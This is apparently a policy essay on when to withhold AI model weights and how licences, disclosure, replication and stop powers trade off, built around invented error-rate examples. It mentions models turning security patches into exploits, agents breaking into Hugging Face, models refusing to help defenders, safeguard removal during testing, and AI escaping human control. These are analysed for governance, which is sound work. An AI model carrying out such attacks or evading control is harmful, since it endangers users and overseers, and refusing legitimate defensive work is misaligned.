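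These figures apply to a developer at the frontier. A developer whose model is no better than the best open model gains no time by withholding its weights.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a new model can find a set of software flaws, and each month defenders repair a share r of those that remain. After t months, the share left is (1 − r)^t. If r is 15%, about 52% of the flaws remain after four months and 32% after seven. The 15% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

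| Share repaired each month (assumed) | Left after two weeks, as with GLM-5.3 | Left after 4 months | Left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 81% | 70% |
| 15% | 92% | 52% | 32% |
| 30% | 84% | 24% | 8% |

If defenders repair only 5% of the remaining flaws each month, most of the flaws are still there when an equally capable open model arrives, so withholding the weights mainly postpones the harm. If they repair 30% a month, they fix more than nine-tenths of the flaws during a seven-month delay. Each extra month of delay also leads to fewer repairs than the month before. At 15% a month, defenders repair 15 of every 100 original flaws in the first month but fewer than six in the seventh.

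The table is probably too optimistic, because some equipment never gets updated. If a fifth of the flaws are in such equipment, and each month defenders repair 15% of the flaws still left in other equipment, 62% of all the flaws remain after four months and 46% after seven.

A repair also protects people only once they install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Publishing a fix can therefore show attackers where the flaw is. If installation takes a month after each repair, at the 15% rate 61% of the flaws are still open to attack after four months and 38% after seven.

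The calculation assumes that defenders have the model, or at least a list of the flaws it found. If the developer shares neither, defenders may repair very little during the delay. An official could measure the actual repair rate by checking how many reported flaws users have fixed after 30, 60 and 90 days.

Withholding the weights for a few months would probably help much less against biological threats, because vaccines and other defences often take years to develop. A developer whose model gives serious help with a biological weapon would have to withhold the weights for much longer, and even that may achieve little if others publish equally capable models in the meantime.

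### What people lose by waiting

Some work can't be done through hosted access alone. A team at AISI needs model weights for some of its safety research, as do outside researchers who study a model's internal workings. Other users want to keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to a special task, or rely on a version that the provider can't change or withdraw.

Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as businesses. AISI estimated that one long run of its attack simulation cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance counts lower costs among the benefits of open models for many industries.

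Restrictions can hurt defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because American models had refused to help due to their safeguards. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The Hugging Face case is a good argument for giving more defenders access to models with fewer restrictions, but that doesn't require publishing the weights.

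Withholding the weights also concentrates power. A developer that admits only a few dozen partners gives them an advantage over their competitors, and it alone decides what research outsiders can do. NTIA valued open weights partly because they let small companies, nonprofits and individuals build on other people's work.

If American developers withhold their weights, users who need open models may turn to foreign ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this has already happened, and that Chinese models are now the default choice worldwide. But Chinese developers may also withhold their weights. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without them, and in October the Chinese government proposed export restrictions on advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the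 draft covers models that meet technical criteria such as 10^26 FLOP of training computation or a top-ten place on relevant rankings. The restrictions would not cover access through hosted services. Downloaded weights cannot be recalled, which makes a dangerous release more serious but would also let users keep the Chinese models they already have.

Developers can avoid many of these drawbacks without publishing their most dangerous models. The Manhattan Institute proposes that leading companies publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Such models could serve many businesses and researchers. They would be less useful for studying dangers that appear only in frontier models, but developers could give selected researchers supervised access to those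 models' weights.

### What a test supports for each option

A test result is a reason to delay releasing the weights if it shows a serious ability that no open model yet has, and if defenders can use the time. The test can't show how long the delay should last, so the developer or official has to estimate that from records of how long past repairs took and from how soon others are likely to catch up. They should also set a date for reviewing the decision. Once an equally capable open model is available, withholding the weights no longer gives defenders more time, though the drawbacks remain.

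Limiting a model to selected partners makes sense if it is dangerous without safeguards and testers can quickly get past the safeguards it has. Public hosted access would then give attackers much of the ability they would get from the model without safeguards. A test can show which of the model's skills the partners need to defend against, but someone still has to choose the partners fairly and make sure their findings reach people who can fix the flaws.

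Hosted access without published weights is suitable for a model that has an ability that could cause serious harm, but whose safeguards hold up well against determined attackers. The evidence for those safeguards has to include tests that attack the finished system, and the developer has to keep watching for misuse after launch.

Publishing the weights requires the strongest evidence, because the decision is permanent and the developer has to show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. Testers should remove the model's refusals, since a low score from a model that still refuses requests is not enough. They should also train it for the harmful task, give it good tools and many attempts, and compare it with the best open models and a fixed earlier baseline. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss. The score should fall well below the danger threshold, because attackers may improve the model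 after release. If post-training can add 30 points in two months, as Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3 suggest, a model that scores five points below the threshold is too close to publish.

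## Choosing and combining the instruments

A legislator writing a rule for models that nobody has built yet cannot study their test results, as an official deciding about a single model can. The fair way to judge such a rule is by its results over many releases.

### One invented year

Suppose a law covers 40 releases in a year, and two of the models are dangerous. The government's test flags 80% of dangerous models but also wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. All of these numbers are assumptions. On average, the year goes like this:

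| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Safe | 3.8 | 34.2 | 38 |
| Total | 5.4 | 34.6 | 40 |

Only about 30% of the models the test flags are dangerous, even though it catches most dangerous models, because safe models are 19 times as common. Actual results can also be worse than the averages. If the test errs independently on the two dangerous models, it has a 36% chance of missing at least one.

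Now suppose officials block every flagged model. Let H be the harm they avoid by holding back one dangerous model, and C the cost of holding back one safe model. They gain 1.6H and lose 3.8C, so blocking pays only if H is more than about 2.4 times C. In general, it pays if

H/C > f(1 − p) / (s × p),

where p is the share of models that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, and f is the share of safe models that it flags.

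H is usually much smaller than the worst harm a model could do. Suppose holding back a safe model costs $200 million, so that blocking has to avoid at least $475 million per dangerous model. A dangerous model with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected cost of $1 billion. If someone else publishes an equally capable model a few months later, blocking might prevent only half of that, or $500 million, which is barely enough. If the chance were 0.5%, blocking would avoid only $250 million, which is too little to justify it.

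### When the answer turns

| Change to the invented year | Flags that are right | Dangerous models missed per year | Break-even H/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| One dangerous model in ten years | 2% | 0.02 | 50 |
| Eight dangerous models a year | 67% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Test catches only 40% of dangerous models | 17% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Test catches 95% of dangerous models | 33% | 0.1 | 2.0 |
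| Test wrongly flags 30% of safe models | 12% | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Test wrongly flags 2% of safe models | 68% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If H is four times C, blocking is worthwhile in the original year. It stops being worthwhile if weak elicitation halves the share of dangerous models that the test catches, or if false alarms triple. The share of models that are dangerous matters most, and officials know least about it.

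Applying a threshold before the main test can improve these odds. If a cheap screen excludes 20 of the safe models and none of the dangerous ones, the test wrongly flags 1.8 models instead of 3.8, and the break-even ratio falls to about 1.1. A poorly designed screen could worsen the odds by excluding a small company's dangerous model.

Once H is more than about ten times C, raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% does more good than cutting false alarms from 10% to 2%, even though cutting false alarms lowers the break-even ratio more. The higher catch rate stops 0.3 more dangerous models a year, while the lower false-alarm rate spares about three safe ones.

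Officials can use this calculation without precise values of H or p, because they only need to know roughly which side of the break-even ratio they are on. The think tank AEI argues that an AI model's risks, unlike a drug's, are too uncertain to assess in this way. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of H or p, but anyone who refuses to make an estimate still has to release the model or hold it back.

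### What a second test changes

Suppose a second team tests every model, with the same error rates as the first team and independent mistakes. For each possible pair of results, the ratio of safe to dangerous models that produce it is the break-even H/C for holding those models back.

| What officials know about the model | Safe models for each dangerous one |
|---|---|
| Both tests flag it | 0.3 |
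| One test flags it, and there is no second test | 2.4 |
| The two tests disagree | 10.7 |
| Nobody has tested it | 19 |
| One test clears it, and there is no second test | 86 |
| Both tests clear it | 385 |

If H is five times C, officials should run a second test on the flagged models and release those it clears. If H is 50 times C, a disagreement between the tests is reason enough to hold a model back, and the second test is more useful for finding dangerous models that the first one cleared.

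If H is 100 times C, even a model that one test has cleared should wait. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same rule, which is to release a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than C to H. For the same ratio and even starting odds, it calculates that testers need at least 915 attempts without a failure if an unsafe model fails once in 100 attempts, and 92,097 if it fails once in 10,000. The simplest formula for independent attempts gives about half as many in each case, but even half of 92,097 is more than most tests can include.

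These gains disappear if the second team reuses the first one's faulty tasks, because officials will then be more confident without being better informed.

### One flagged model under five instruments

A flagged model from the invented year has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Suppose its developer plans to open hosted access in two weeks.

| Instrument | Who knows about the flag | Who can act | How fast | Mistake it makes more likely |
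|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer and the government's testers | The developer | The same day, if it chooses to | Releasing a dangerous model |
| Disclosure | The regulator, and the public if the law requires publication | The developer, and any customers or network defenders who read the report | Others can start when the report appears, often on launch day | Releasing a dangerous model, though with some warning |
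| Replication | The second team and whoever commissioned it | Nobody new | Weeks, so the launch may come first | Trusting a wrong result, if both tests share a flaw |
| Stop power | Officials, if someone tells them | Officials, or a judge they persuade | Days after they have the evidence | Acting too late against a dangerous model |
| Licence | The agency | The agency, which can block the release by doing nothing | At once, because the developer has to wait for permission | Holding back a safe model |

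Voluntary testing leaves the release decision to the developer, whose losses differ from the public's. A developer that holds a model back loses sales, but most of the victims of an attack would be people outside the company. If the developer would bear a tenth of the harm and all of the loss from waiting, its break-even ratio is about 24 instead of 2.4. A rational developer would then release many models that the public would want held back.

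*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that buyers can narrow this gap. A hospital has to answer to its patients and a bank to its regulator, so both should prefer a developer that can show who checked the system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. By the paper's own account, this happens only if buyers, insurers and owners ask those questions and act on the answers. Pressure from buyers seems more likely to prevent a faulty diagnosis, which hurts the buyer, than a cyberattack on someone who never bought the model.

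The invented year can also be used to compare a stop power with a licence. Suppose both systems can use two tests. Officials with a stop power have to prove danger, so they act only when both tests flag a model, while a licensing agency refuses a model if either test flags it. The stop power then holds back 1.28 dangerous models and 0.38 safe ones a year, and the licence holds back 1.92 dangerous models and 7.22 safe ones. The licence stops 0.64 more dangerous models but holds back 6.84 more safe ones, so it is the better choice only if H is more than about 10.7 times C.

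That comparison makes the stop power look better than it is, because it assumes that officials always hear about the danger in time. If they hear about only half of the cases, the licence becomes the better choice at a ratio of about 5.5. But the licence is more expensive to run, because the agency must also arrange a second test for the 34.6 models that the first one clears.

An agency may also refuse more models than the numbers justify. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose decisions others evaluate after they know the outcome. Such a regulator limits or delays approvals even when it isn't waiting for new information. In the invented year, an official who takes ten times as much blame for harm from an approved model as for an equally harmful delay will act as if H were ten times larger.

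*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) compares authorisation with liability and with the power to withdraw a product after bad news. It concludes that authorisation should be lenient whenever governments use it. That conclusion seems right for hosted models but much less convincing for published weights.

### What each instrument needs from the others

A licence needs a valid test. If a test flags 10% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, blocking the flagged models works no better than blocking models at random. The break-even ratio is 19, the same as for untested models. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) expects an AI equivalent of drug approval to lead to political punishment, and without a valid test, developers would have trouble telling that from an honest refusal. A valid, published test wouldn't prevent such punishment, but it would help a court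 or a journalist to notice it.

Testing needs someone with the authority to act on the results. Otherwise, any response depends on the developer's goodwill, and the testing programme may be cut in the next budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that ethics functions in organisations only advise if they lack the authority to stop a product, and that advisory functions are the first to be cut. A government testing centre is a different kind of body, but it could face the same problem.

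Without replication, a capability threshold depends on one tester's judgement. If that tester wrongly flags 30% of safe models instead of 10%, the break-even ratio triples, and nobody else could notice. Replicating only the flagged results would leave the misses hidden, so the second team should also test a random sample of the models that passed. Both teams could practise in a secure laboratory on models deliberately trained to be dangerous. This would let officials estimate the catch rate, which they can't do from ordinary releases because they don't know which of those models are dangerous.

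Auditors depend on disclosure. Brundage and colleagues note that detailed transparency requirements make developers commit to claims worth verifying, and that whistleblower protections and clear liability rules also help auditing. But more paperwork does not replace the audit. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) points out that adding documents to a process the developer controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification.

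Disclosure also needs readers who can act on the information. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier, stricter bill, favours a "trust but verify" approach. It describes transparency as most valuable when it is purposeful, actionable and focused on outcomes.

### Information first or permission first

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each, it considers whether the technical methods exist, whether the government has the staff and institutions, and what other goals would suffer. It finds that all four share many problems and that some are worse for licensing, such as how to write standards for a model with no single purpose and how to deal with updates.

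They also found that the categories overlap. A duty to publish benchmark scores can work like an audit, and a rule that the government must review an audit before deployment can work like a licence. Legislators should therefore focus more on who can refuse a release than on what a bill calls its instrument.

Guha and colleagues recommend starting by gathering information. Developers would report harmful events, as several federal agencies already require in other industries, and a public body would oversee private auditors. They advise against a single new agency for all of AI, because at least eight agencies already have some authority over it.

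They also doubt that restricting models would do much about biological weapons, and they suggest that inspecting the laboratories that make genetic material might achieve more. Wikipedia contained pointers similar to those that chatbots gave in a widely reported study. In terms of the invented year, they think H is small because holding back the model prevents little of the harm. That view was reasonable in 2024, and the evidence on biology is still unsettled, but it is much harder to defend for cyberattacks now that some models can take over a simulated company network without help.

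In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take a different view of where to start. They call approval before release a sound policy and would consider applying it to training, hosted access and the publication of weights. They argue that governments usually regulate after a disaster, which may be too late if an AI system escapes human control. If the harm (H) is as large as they think, even a poor test justifies holding models back. But their paper is mainly a legal analysis and does not estimate how often an agency would be wrong. They also concede that administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

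The drug agency's record supports that concession. Guha and colleagues report that its median review time for standard applications fell from 2.8 years for applications between 1986 and 1992 to 10.1 months in 2018. Researchers found that the agency may have saved time by relying on less evidence. A licensing agency under pressure to keep up with AI developers could do the same, which would raise both of its error rates. One of the drug agency's newer ideas looks more useful. It has begun to let makers of medical devices that use AI describe planned updates in advance, so that the original approval covers them.

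CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and commitments up to June 2026. It finds broad agreement that developers should write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce risks. Requirements for outside evaluation are more contentious. California's legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York removed one from the RAISE Act, while Illinois kept one in its law. The comparison shows what legislatures will pass, which is a poor guide to what works. It also dates quickly. For example, CSIS found that state legislators had lost interest in kill switches, and only weeks later the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress.

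The case for requiring information before licences is stronger for most models, because reports and repeated tests provide the data needed for licensing decisions. It is weakest for releases that cannot be undone, because the first report of harm may come too late to help. A legislature could therefore require disclosure and replication of tests for every covered model, but require a licence only to publish the weights of models that cross a measured threshold. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable to licensing, but it also lists steps that governments should seriously pursue before they apply approval rules to frontier models.

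### Four questions for a legislator

1. Can the danger be measured? If a test flags dangerous models far more often than safe ones, a law can attach consequences to the result. If nobody can show that it does, a licence would hold back models almost at random. The law should then require disclosure and incident reports, and pay for better tests.

2. Can the release be undone? Suppose harm would build up evenly over a year, and officials could withdraw a hosted model after one month. Blocking the model beforehand would prevent only a twelfth of the harm, so the year's harm would have to be about 28 times the cost of holding back a safe model. With published weights, blocking could prevent all of it, at least until someone publishes an equally capable model. A hosted model that could cause a catastrophe in its first week belongs with the published weights. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in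 *Approval regulation and learning*, study the same choice for company mergers, where regulators also learn more afterwards but find it costly to reverse what has happened.

3. Is there a competent and independent decider? Officials who can't rerun a test shouldn't have the last word on it, and neither should officials whom a developer or a president can punish for the answer. Until such a body exists, a stop power that a court supervises is safer than a licence. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* expects that setting up a licensing agency and its standards would take months, if not years, so a legislature that may want one later should start hiring and testing now.

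4. What happens if the decider is late or wrong? If the agency in the invented year finishes only 30 of its 40 reviews, the other ten models include 0.5 dangerous ones on average. Refusing all ten by default pays only if H is more than 19 times C. That is plausible for published weights but less so for hosted models. To expose wrong decisions, the law should allow an outside appeal and require the agency to publish how often a second test contradicts it, including when it approved a model.
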